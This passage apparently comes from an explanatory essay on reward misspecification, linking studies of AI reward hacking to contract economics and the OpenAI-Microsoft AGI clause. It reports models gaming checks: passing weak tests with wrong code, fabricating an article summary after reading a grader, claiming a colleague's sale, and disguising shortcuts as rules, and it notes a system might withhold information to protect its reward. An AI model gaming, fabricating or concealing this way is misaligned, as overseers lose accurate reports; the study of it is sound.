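Zhang's evidence on where the wrong programs came from is stronger. If the models had been learning to exploit the tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests should have grown. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Untrained models also produced the same wrong outputs. Among programs that passed the weak tests, 9 of the 11 recurring errors that Zhang checked were at least as common before training as after. On the problem with the largest recurring error, all 55 wrong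 programs were different, whereas a model that had discovered a trick would probably reuse it.

Zhang could predict which problems would produce false positives. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang recorded what share of those that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. On the problems this audit flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the others.

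To answer the objection that 400 steps were too few, Zhang ran two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The result for one of them means little, because the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

### Inherited mistakes and learned tricks

In theory, a model at the optimum of the RLVR objective has the same ratio of false positives to right answers as the original model, and Zhang's result is close to this. The train puzzles do not fit this pattern, because shortcuts continued to become more common after the model had stopped getting better at finding rules.

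Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation based on how many problems share an accepted wrong answer. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and exactly one chosen wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Suppose the checker accepts "11" as the answer to 6 × 7. Rewarding the network for writing "11" there makes it more likely to write "11" elsewhere, since it uses the same parameters for every problem. Penalties counteract this if the checker rejects "11" on the other 63 problems, but if it accepts "11" on all of them, the reward on each problem makes "11" more likely on the others.

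Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the checker would accept. Training cut this to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64, the average across ten runs was 16%, with a range of 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave every problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing learned on one could affect another.

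Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagree because their loopholes differ in this way. The wrong programs that Zhang found were each specific to one problem, so learning them would have helped a model little on other problems. Listing the trains works on every train puzzle, and a one-word reply meets many constraints, so their explanation would predict growth in both cases.

This hypothesis rests on a toy model in which the researchers planted the wrong answers. Nobody has measured how widely the loopholes in the larger experiments are shared. Zhang's false positives also persisted, whereas the isolated ones in the toy model mostly disappeared at ordinary learning rates. Still, the hypothesis would explain results that otherwise conflict, and it is a reason not to assume that Zhang's reassuring result holds for a criterion with a general loophole.

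Whether accepted errors are shared across problems or scattered also affects which loopholes are worth closing first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors, so counting those errors would not have distinguished them. Removing the one wrong answer that all problems shared left the trained network with 99% accuracy, while removing the scattered ones left it with 91%. At the higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points.

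### What reasoning training does to finished models

Most people use models whose training they cannot inspect or repeat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested such models in eight settings, including the programming problem with one wrong test and the customer service job already described. In another setting, the model must complete several tasks and save its answers, but the file describing one task is empty. A grading script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In a sales setting, the model cannot reach its quota honestly but can record a colleague's sale as its own.

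Every leading model gamed the criterion at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

The group also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Every model gamed more often after the training, with increases ranging from 32% for OLMo 3 to 170%. These are relative increases, so a gaming rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. Gaming roughly quadrupled in the programming and data-entry settings and rose by 43% on average in the others. All four models had trained on mathematics and code with automatic checks, so the effect was largest on tasks that resemble the training.

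The comparison cannot show that faulty rewards caused the increase. Reasoning training also makes a model more capable, which alone could enable it to exploit more loopholes. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, and its "before" model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, which suggests that learning to reason may account for part of the effect. The evidence is more direct for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a report in which its developer, Anthropic, attributes some of the model's habit of writing code for particular tests to training that rewarded this behaviour.

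Two simple countermeasures helped, but unevenly. The first let the model decline a task it could not do. This reduced gaming on the empty-file task to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. The option to decline helped less on the programming problems. Across the settings where the researchers offered it, models from OpenAI and xAI gamed far less, while the others changed little or gamed slightly more.

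The second countermeasure was an instruction not to use the specific loophole. It nearly eliminated false sales records and lowered the overall rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely gamed. The effect on programming problems was again modest. The instruction would probably help less in ordinary use, because an owner who knew the loophole well enough to forbid it could often close it instead.

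The newest models in these tests, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were no longer the leading models by late 2026. The rates may have risen or fallen substantially since the tests.

### Harder tasks and longer reasoning

The false-positive formula implies that a pass on a harder task is more likely to come from a loophole. Helff and colleagues' results support this. They tested finished models on 1,000 train puzzles of increasing difficulty. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini used shortcuts once on the easier half and 82 times on the harder half. The next table shows its results on the 250 hardest puzzles.

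| Reasoning effort | Found a genuine rule | Used a shortcut | Share of accepted answers that were shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 23% | 7% | 24% |
| High | 44% | 24% | 35% |

More reasoning helped the model find more genuine rules, but the number of shortcuts grew faster. On the original check alone, the success rate rose from 8% to 68%.

Yoon and colleagues found that difficulty had a similar effect in training. Their models struggled most with constraints on individual words. Training on the constraints alone raised compliance most for these word-level constraints, but it also lowered quality most for them.

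A more capable model does not necessarily use more shortcuts. The full-size GPT-5 used four on the 1,000 puzzles, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the family, used 368, nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study. The larger model presumably used fewer because it found the real rule more often. None of the models trained without RLVR used a shortcut, but neither did two OLMo 3 models trained with it. A later version trained with RLVR for longer used 13. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

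Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train is eastbound if it has this car or that car, naming every car in turn. Helff and colleagues think this suggests that training encourages models to conceal what they are doing. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, and the model put the only answer it had in that form.

The evidence that more reasoning increases gaming is weaker outside these puzzles. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at two levels of reasoning effort. All six gamed more at the higher level, but the error bars overlapped for three. Each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. When the two Claude models did not reason at all, they gamed about as much as they did at high effort, or more.

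A model that doesn't know the intended goal can easily appear to be gaming its reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted for language models the simple gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, which measure intended behaviour separately from reward. In one of them, an agent earns points for stepping on arrows around a race track and is meant to complete laps. GPT-5 mini kept stepping back and forth between two squares, but the instructions never said that the aim was to complete laps. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that this was the aim, its average score for intended behaviour rose from −9 to 22.

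A model can also score well because it misunderstands the test. A reasoning version of the same model did very well on a test of whether an agent would avoid being shut down, but it had mistaken the square that triggers the shutdown for something to collect, so it moved directly onto it.

The pair also trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. This raised the reward but did not improve the intended behaviour, and sometimes made that behaviour worse. They attribute the failure to the models' early competence, since a model that can already earn reward with one method keeps using it and never tries the safer one.

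### Code that passes and code that people accept

Zhang's problems can be solved in a few lines of Python. For larger software tasks, Zhang cites Rajan's 2026 audit of the test suites in R2E-Gym and SWE-bench Verified, the filtered benchmark from OpenAI's review. In between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted at least one wrong solution. Pass rates across 134 public entries also looked inflated on the tasks where wrong solutions passed most easily.

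A suite counts as faulty if it accepts one bad solution, even one that models almost never write, so this figure does not mean that a quarter of passing solutions are wrong. In Zhang's comparison, about 30% of the training problems had detectable leaks, but only about 15% of the rewarded programs were false positives, and only half of those were truly wrong.

A correct program can also fall short of what its owner wants. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied whether the maintainers of software projects would accept code that passes the tests. In a small 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from real projects, but none of its solutions could be merged without changes. METR reported in 2026 that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests.

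Many of those rejections were for things the tests didn't cover, such as readable code, documentation and the project's own conventions. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which an agent neglects whatever the proxy leaves out. It is a milder failure than gaming, because a maintainer could often have asked for changes and then accepted the work, though METR's studies gave the models no chance to revise.

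### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Forecasting questions offer another automatic reward, the Brier score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, together with news headlines from before the forecast date. They later trained it on 100,000 more program-generated questions. On 1,265 new questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. That was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1, but well short of the 0.151 of Polymarket's prices.

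The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but in Turtel and colleagues' first attempts, the standard training method, GRPO, produced a model that put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. They blame the way GRPO rescales rewards. It generates several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

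Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model produces one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores 0.01 better on average. But with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference, however small, into +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse one. The 100% forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

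The criterion was sound, but the optimiser effectively replaced it with another. When the researchers left out the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 8%. The model also began to mix Chinese with English and write broken sentences, since the score depended only on the final number. The researchers had to add penalties for unreadable text.

A second difficulty is that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. The best forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but a forecast of 100% earns a higher reward whenever the die lands on six. Telling a 60% chance from a 50% chance takes roughly a hundred similar questions. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, therefore used market prices as the target instead of outcomes. If the price of a heavily traded contract is close to the true probability, each question gives the model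 a far more precise training signal.

Levy first tested the idea on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model for coming close to the answer. For a second model, a random draw replaced the answer with 0 or 100, so an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100. After 512 problems, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for writing its answer in the correct format, did about as well as the second or slightly better.

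Results on real questions were similar. When Levy trained models on how questions had resolved, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the prices of 512 Polymarket contracts came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

That comparison favours the trained model, because Levy scored both against the prices it had learned to match, not against what happened. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also says that the outcome-based experiments used the division by the standard deviation, which weakens their results. Turtel and colleagues showed that a model can learn from outcomes alone, given enough questions and a suitable training method. Training on prices lets a model learn from fewer questions, but the model also copies the market's mistakes. With either target, the model learns to predict how a question will resolve, which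 can differ from what happens. A price includes traders' guesses about unwritten rules and about how a vote will go, so a model that matches the price learns those guesses too.

A model that can see the market price while it forecasts can score well even more easily, by moving its forecast towards that price. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search the web before answering, and hid the price from it. In their tests, models that could see the price moved towards it and none reliably beat it, so their scores were a poor measure of their research. The model could also earn a near-perfect score by finding the outcome online. The researchers therefore blocked prediction market sites, removed pages dated after the forecast, and had another AI model screen each remaining result.

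With the price hidden, the trained model had an average Brier score of 0.254 on 265 difficult questions, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Afifi and colleagues describe this as beating the frontier, but always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. Their scoring rule also gives 0.25 to each declined question, so a model that declined all 265 would have ranked first.

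## Why complete criteria cannot be written: the theory of incomplete contracts

A more careful designer would probably have closed many of the loopholes in these experiments. But economists, who have long studied the same problem in agreements between people, mostly assume that nobody can close every gap. A complete contract would state what each party must do and what each receives in every situation that could arise. Real contracts fall short of this, so economists study how to make the best of an incomplete one.

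### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The parties probably don't intend the seller to have to deliver if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to have to pay for rotten peas.

Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the event, and others because covering it would cost too much. Suppose the library's owner knows of 300 unusual events that her offer does not cover, each with an independent 1% chance of happening. A clause covering one event costs $200 to write, and a dispute over an uncovered event costs $5,000. Each clause would save her only $50 on average, so she is right to leave out all 300, even though there is a 95% chance that at least one of the events will happen. She could save money by writing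 only the clauses she will need if she could predict which ones those are, but Wen and colleagues' models did little better than chance at predicting which Polymarket questions would end in a dispute.

A third kind of gap concerns facts that both parties can see but neither can prove. The owner and the contractor may both know that his code is too tangled for anyone else to maintain, but a court could not establish this at a reasonable cost. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. A bonus for maintainable code is then a weak promise, since the owner can refuse to pay it whatever the code is like. RLVR has a similar limit, because a program that counts repeated words cannot detect that "config" does not explain a function, even though this is obvious to anyone who reads it.

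Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or prefer to let a judge decide once the facts are known. Sometimes one party keeps quiet to gain an advantage. If the contractor knows that his code depends on an outside service that will soon shut down, asking for a clause about it would reveal the problem and lower his fee.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

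Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the decisions that a contract leaves open, which somebody must have the right to make. They call these rights residual rights of control, and define ownership of an asset as holding them. The owner of a machine, for example, can use it in any way that no contract rules out.

The right to decide matters even if the parties can bargain once the unforeseen event has happened, because it affects how much each side gets from the bargain, and therefore how much each will prepare for it. Suppose the library will need changes next year that nobody can yet describe. The contractor can spend $3,000 studying the code, which would make the later work worth $4,000 more. The client can spend $6,000 adapting her own systems, which would add $10,000. No court could verify either kind of preparation, so the contract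 cannot require it.

After preparing, the two parties equally split whatever they gain by cooperating. Without a deal, whoever controls the code could get 80% of the value of their own preparation, and the other party could get none of theirs.

| Who controls the code | Contractor's return on $3,000 | Client's return on $6,000 | Who prepares | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | $3,600 | $5,000 | Contractor | $1,000 |
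| Client | $2,000 | $9,000 | Client | $4,000 |

The client should therefore control the code, although the contractor will then skip preparation worth more than it costs. Under a complete contract, both would prepare, for a joint gain of $5,000. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the general rule that joint profit is highest when control goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. Hart and John Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to groups of people and assets. One result is that assets that are useless apart should have a single owner, because two owners could each withhold their asset to demand better terms from the other.

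A prediction market's resolver holds the same kind of right, the right to fill gaps in the criteria. A trader who expects the platform to fill them unpredictably gains less from careful research, just as the contractor gains less from studying code he doesn't control. Giving traders this right would be worse, because each would choose the answer that earns them money.

A formal right to decide is also of little use without information. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever knows enough to make the choice. If the owner knows enough to overrule the contractor half the time, the contractor has less reason to spend a week comparing designs. The owner may get better work by staying uninformed, because the contractor can then trust her not to interfere. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that how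 readily an advanced AI system shares information could similarly depend on its estimate of what its overseers already know.

### Could the parties report what a court can't see?

Eric Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged the theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that even if people can't describe future events, they can base a contract on the possible payoffs, as long as they can foresee those, and fill in the physical details later. A court doesn't need to see what happened if the contract gives the parties a reason to report it truthfully.

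Moore and Rafael Repullo had earlier described a simple scheme of this kind. Suppose a finished library is worth $14,000 to the owner if it is easy to maintain and $10,000 if it is not, and she has promised to pay what it is worth to her. Both parties know whether it is easy to maintain.

1. The owner announces a value. If she announces $14,000, she pays it and the deal is over.
2. If she announces $10,000, the contractor can accept that price or challenge her.
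3. After a challenge, she pays a $10,000 fine and must either buy the library for $12,000 or walk away.
4. If she buys, the contractor gets the price and her fine. If she walks away, he also pays a $10,000 fine, and an outsider keeps both.

If the library is worth $14,000, an owner who lies and is challenged will still buy, because buying is better than leaving with nothing. She loses $8,000 overall, and the contractor collects $22,000 instead of $10,000, so he has good reason to challenge. If he challenged when the library was worth only $10,000, she would walk away, and he would lose the sale and pay a fine. The owner therefore does best by telling the truth, and nobody pays a fine. The court only has to check the record of what each party announced.

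The usual reply is that people renegotiate. After the owner walks away, she still wants the library and the contractor still wants to sell it. If they then split its value equally, she gets $7,000 by walking away from a good library and only $2,000 by buying it, so she walks away. The challenge fails, and lying becomes safe. In this example, the parties can repair the scheme by lowering the post-challenge price to $6,000, so that she again buys only a good library. But Hart and Moore (1999) and Ilya Segal (1999) show that such repairs can fail when the parties cannot commit to not renegotiating. In their models, as the number of possible versions of the product grows, even the best contract achieves little more than having no contract.

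The scheme also depends on each party being sure of what the other knows. Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) proved that slight doubt about this can break such mechanisms. When Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening (2021) tested them in the laboratory, people retaliated against justified challenges, which made others reluctant to challenge at all. Most participants opted out of the mechanism when they had the choice.

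UMA's system of bonds and challenges resembles Moore and Repullo's scheme, but a challenge in UMA leads to a vote, while a challenge in their scheme leads to a choice that reveals what the owner knows. Maskin and Tirole's mathematics still holds, but their critics doubt that real people could run the mechanism, and the laboratory results support this doubt.

### How strongly to reward a flawed measure

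An owner who can't write a complete contract can still choose how much money depends on an incomplete one. Suppose the contractor puts effort *a*₁ into useful work and *a*₂ into gaming the tests, and let *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). Let *f* be the weights of the two activities in the owner's goal and *g* their weights in the criterion, so the goal is worth *f·a* and the measured score is *g·a*. Effort costs the contractor |*a*|²/2 = (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2.

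He receives a fixed fee plus a bonus of *b* per point of score. He therefore maximises

$$b\,(g\cdot a) - \frac{|a|^2}{2}$$

and chooses *a = bg*. The fixed fee decides how the two share the gains without changing what he does, and it has to be high enough to make up for his effort. The owner should thus choose the bonus that maximises the value of the work minus the cost of the effort:

$$b\,(f\cdot g) - \frac{b^2|g|^2}{2}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2}$$

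Suppose the owner values only the useful work, so *f* = (1, 0), but a unit of gaming raises the score twice as much as a unit of useful work, so *g* = (1, 2). Then *f·g* = 1 and |*g*|² = 5, so the best bonus rate is 1/5, or 0.2.

| Bonus rate | Useful work | Gaming | Score | Value minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
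| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |

The full rate of 1 would be right for a perfect measure, but here it turns a gain of 0.1 into a loss of 1.5. The contractor does twice as much gaming as useful work at every rate, but a weak bonus is still better because the benefit rises in proportion to *b* while the cost of effort rises in proportion to *b*².

George Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Incentive Contracts*, describes the quality of a measure by the angle θ between *f* and *g*. The owner can gain at most |*f*|² cos²θ / 2. Here cos²θ is one fifth, so the best bonus yields 0.1, compared with 0.5 under a perfect measure. If she could cut the weight of gaming in the score from 2 to 0.5, the best bonus rate would rise to 0.8 and the gain to 0.4. Improving the test therefore gains her far more than fine-tuning the bonus, and a better test also justifies a stronger bonus. If the weight stays at 2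 and each unit of gaming also destroys a unit of value, *f* is (1, −1), *f·g* is negative and she should pay no bonus.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) found that when an agent has several tasks and only some can be measured, a bonus can do harm even if nobody cheats. Suppose a contractor on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how he divides them. If the owner asks, he will spend 20 hours on new features and 20 on security. Once she pays him even a cent per feature, he has a reason to spend all 40 hours on features.

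Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is a teacher, who may do a better job on a fixed salary than on one tied to test scores. A fixed salary only works if people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. They also suggest dividing the tasks, so that one person does the measurable ones with strong incentives and someone else does the rest.

Weak incentives are a less obvious remedy for AI. The owner has to pay for the effort the contractor puts into gaming, but an AI system's wasted effort may use only some computing time. Weaker rewards then protect her mainly when the gaming itself does damage. In the RLVR calculation, a larger β also reduced both right answers and false positives without improving their ratio.

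### How law and relationships fill the gaps

Buyers and sellers don't have to write out every term of a contract, because the law supplies some of them. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code makes it an implied term of most sales by merchants that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, so a buyer of peas doesn't usually need a clause about rot. The Code can also excuse a seller when delivery becomes impracticable because of an event that both sides assumed would not happen.

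The code also requires good faith in performing and enforcing a contract. In *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991), an American appeals court considered how far this duty goes. A lease let a tenant ask the landlord to finance improvements and, if negotiations failed, buy the property at a price set by a formula. The tenant asked for financing without mentioning the clause, and the landlord, apparently unaware of it, refused. The tenant then claimed the right to buy the property for well below its market price. The court held that deliberately exploiting the landlord's oversight could breach the duty of good faith, and sent the case back for a trial on what the tenant had intended.

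Intention matters in such a case, whereas an automatic check would have tested only whether the tenant had asked and the landlord had refused. But courts are reluctant to use good faith to override a term the parties wrote plainly. The traders suing Polymarket over the Strategy market rely partly on the duty of good faith.

People also keep vague promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose the contractor could save $2,000 by gaming this month's tests, and would lose the client for good when she found out. Her business brings him a profit of $500 a month, and each month there is a 90% chance that the relationship will continue into the next. His expected future profit is then

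$$500 \times \frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 4{,}500$$

so he does better to work honestly. If the chance is only 75%, his future profit is $1,500 and gaming pays. The client doesn't have to prove anything to a court, only to notice the problem herself. This makes repeated dealing useful for facts that are observable but not verifiable, and of little use when an agent expects to leave soon.

A written criterion can leave details to be settled later. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody works out what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because the permitted speed is set before anyone drives, whereas a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they are better suited to situations that come up often.

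For example, suppose a detailed rule costs $10,000 to write and $10 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $500 to write and $400 to apply to each case. The rule costs less in total if there are 25 or more cases. A training run may apply its check millions of times, so a rule is the obvious choice. A market on one politician's clothing may need only one decision, which favours a standard.

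This calculation leaves out gaming. An agent can look for a loophole in a rule before acting, but under a standard he has to guess how somebody will judge him afterwards. The drawback of a standard is that it gives the resolver discretion, and traders in the Zelensky market had to predict how the resolver would use it.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have the same gaps as contracts, for much the same reasons. Designers cannot foresee every situation. They may also decide that covering another one isn't worth the engineering time, or want something that no known method can turn into a reward. The two researchers therefore treat a misspecified reward as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and urge designers to plan for it. Hadfield-Menell's related work on inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence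 about the intended goal.

One idea they take from economics is to "sell the firm to the agent". A manager who buys a business collects the profits and bears the losses, so he has a reason to care about consequences that no bonus scheme covers. An AI system that tags photographs could be rewarded for correct tags and also for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. Offensive labels would then lower its reward even if nobody had thought to forbid them.

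This would help with some omissions, but each of these measures is also a proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, adding revenue to the reward doesn't protect people whose losses never affect revenue. The tagging system would also lack the private values and legal duties that a business owner has beyond the accounts.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put more weight on what surrounds a contract. They discuss a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room before someone puts a vase in its path. The robot earns a reward only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase because she knows she may have to pay for the breakage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

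A rule about vases would not solve this, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, the patients themselves may believe that breaking it would make them worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's values into an AI system is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want the system to predict which actions a community would treat as wrong, and to count that judgement against those actions when it chooses.

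This differs from learning what one user prefers. A customer might want the robot to finish quickly even if it breaks things, while her neighbours and a court would object. This also requires two separate abilities, predicting an objection and acting on it. Several of Choi and colleagues' models could predict the objection but did not act on it when they gave a single gold ring to a user who wanted more.

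### Where the comparison may fail

A developer can try to shape an AI system's aims directly, whereas an employer has to take a worker's aims largely as they are and pay him to act against them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this as a "seemingly critical difference". If training could reliably produce a system that shared its owner's goal, there would be no conflict to manage, and gaps in the wording of the criteria would matter much less.

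They answer that the system learns from the stated reward, so any error in that reward can reappear in its aims. That can happen, but training on a flawed check doesn't always teach a model to exploit the flaw, as Zhang's programming experiment showed. Models also learn a great deal about ordinary expectations from their training text. Telling Qwen3 the purpose of the race track was enough to sharply raise its score for intended behaviour. A robot from 2018 had no comparable way to use an explanation, so the vase example understates what current systems can infer.

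Punishment is harder to carry over to AI systems. A contractor can lose money in a lawsuit, or lose work if their reputation suffers. An AI system usually has no money of its own. It also has no career to protect, and its developer can delete it or start another copy. In the condition for when interference is worthwhile, the expected cost *C* may therefore be little more than computing time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context".

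One proposal is to build in an equivalent of guilt by subtracting reward whenever the system predicts that people would condemn its action. Designers would still have to train and test the predictor, which brings back the problem of a flawed measure. If the prediction depends on what people are likely to notice, the system can also reduce the penalty by hiding what it did. Penalising the action itself, whether or not people are likely to notice it, would avoid this, but such a penalty is harder to train because somebody has to detect the action first.

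Later legal work also raises doubts about sanctions. *Governing AI Agents* (Noam Kolt, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to AI and warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that act very fast, at large scale and for reasons that people cannot interpret. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their principals would like them to break it. This doesn't require the AI to fear punishment, but developers still have to make the obedience reliable. Existing law can at least supply many terms that no task description would include.

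The owner of an AI system has some advantages over an employer. She can run the same model on a task a thousand times, change one detail, and see whether its behaviour changes. No employer could do this with a contractor, so she may be able to verify facts about a model that a court could never verify about a person. She can also usually change the reward without the system's consent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a more strategic system might withhold information to protect its current reward, which would put the owner in something closer to a negotiation.

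### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a criterion that neither company could define well. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for commercialising OpenAI's technology. The agreement made an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would cover only technology from before that point. According to The Decoder, the exception was meant to prevent one profit-driven company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world.

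The definition left unclear whether "most" work meant most jobs, most hours or most wages, and whether a system had to do the work or only be capable of it. The contract dealt with this by giving OpenAI the right to decide, as in Grossman and Hart's theory. But OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI, because it could then cut off Microsoft's access. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, reports that OpenAI executives discussed doing so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but the company was so far behind in AI that it agreed anyway.

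When Microsoft invested again in 2023, the parties reportedly added a test for "sufficient AGI". OpenAI's technology would pass if it could generate the maximum profits to which its early investors were entitled, about 100 billion dollars in total. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's share was 92 billion at the time. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents in which Microsoft targeted a return of the same amount. OpenAI's board would decide whether the technology passed, but Microsoft had to approve the method.

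Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence, since a company could earn 100 billion dollars from a narrow product or lose money on a very general system. The test makes more sense if its purpose was to protect the investors' return. The Decoder wrote in an earlier report on the same agreement that the systems had to *generate* the returns, but according to the later account they only had to be *able* to. Even as a test of returns, this was harder to settle than it looked, because accountants can check past profits but would need a forecast to judge what a system could earn.

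The clause affected negotiations although nobody invoked it. By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its business and cut the 20% of revenue it paid to Microsoft. Microsoft could block the restructuring, and used that power to press for the clause's removal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar effect in the economics of renegotiation, where the original terms determine each side's position in bargaining over new ones.

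In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a revised agreement that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Less would also depend on whether AGI had been reached, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Verification would still end the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights, and could end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before 2030.

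A panel removes the obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed a usable definition, which the announcement did not include. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decides | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
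| 2019 | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's access to new technology |
| 2023, as reported | Can earn early investors their maximum profits | OpenAI's board, using a method that Microsoft approves | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | An unpublished contractual definition | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies | Revenue share, exclusivity and research methods |
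| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing announced |

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the test with dates and amounts. The amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and keeps it in force through 2032. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". GeekWire cites a report that the cap is 38 billion dollars. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force.

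OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later supported that reading. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, which a year earlier could have started a dispute over billions of dollars. He replied that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*The New Stack*, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

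Anyone can check whether 2032 has arrived or OpenAI has paid 38 billion dollars, so the new terms should be much easier to enforce. They also drop the protection the original clause was meant to provide. If OpenAI builds a system before 2032 that clearly meets its charter's definition, Microsoft will have a licence to it, though OpenAI can now license it to other companies.

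## Ways to write and enforce criteria that track the goal

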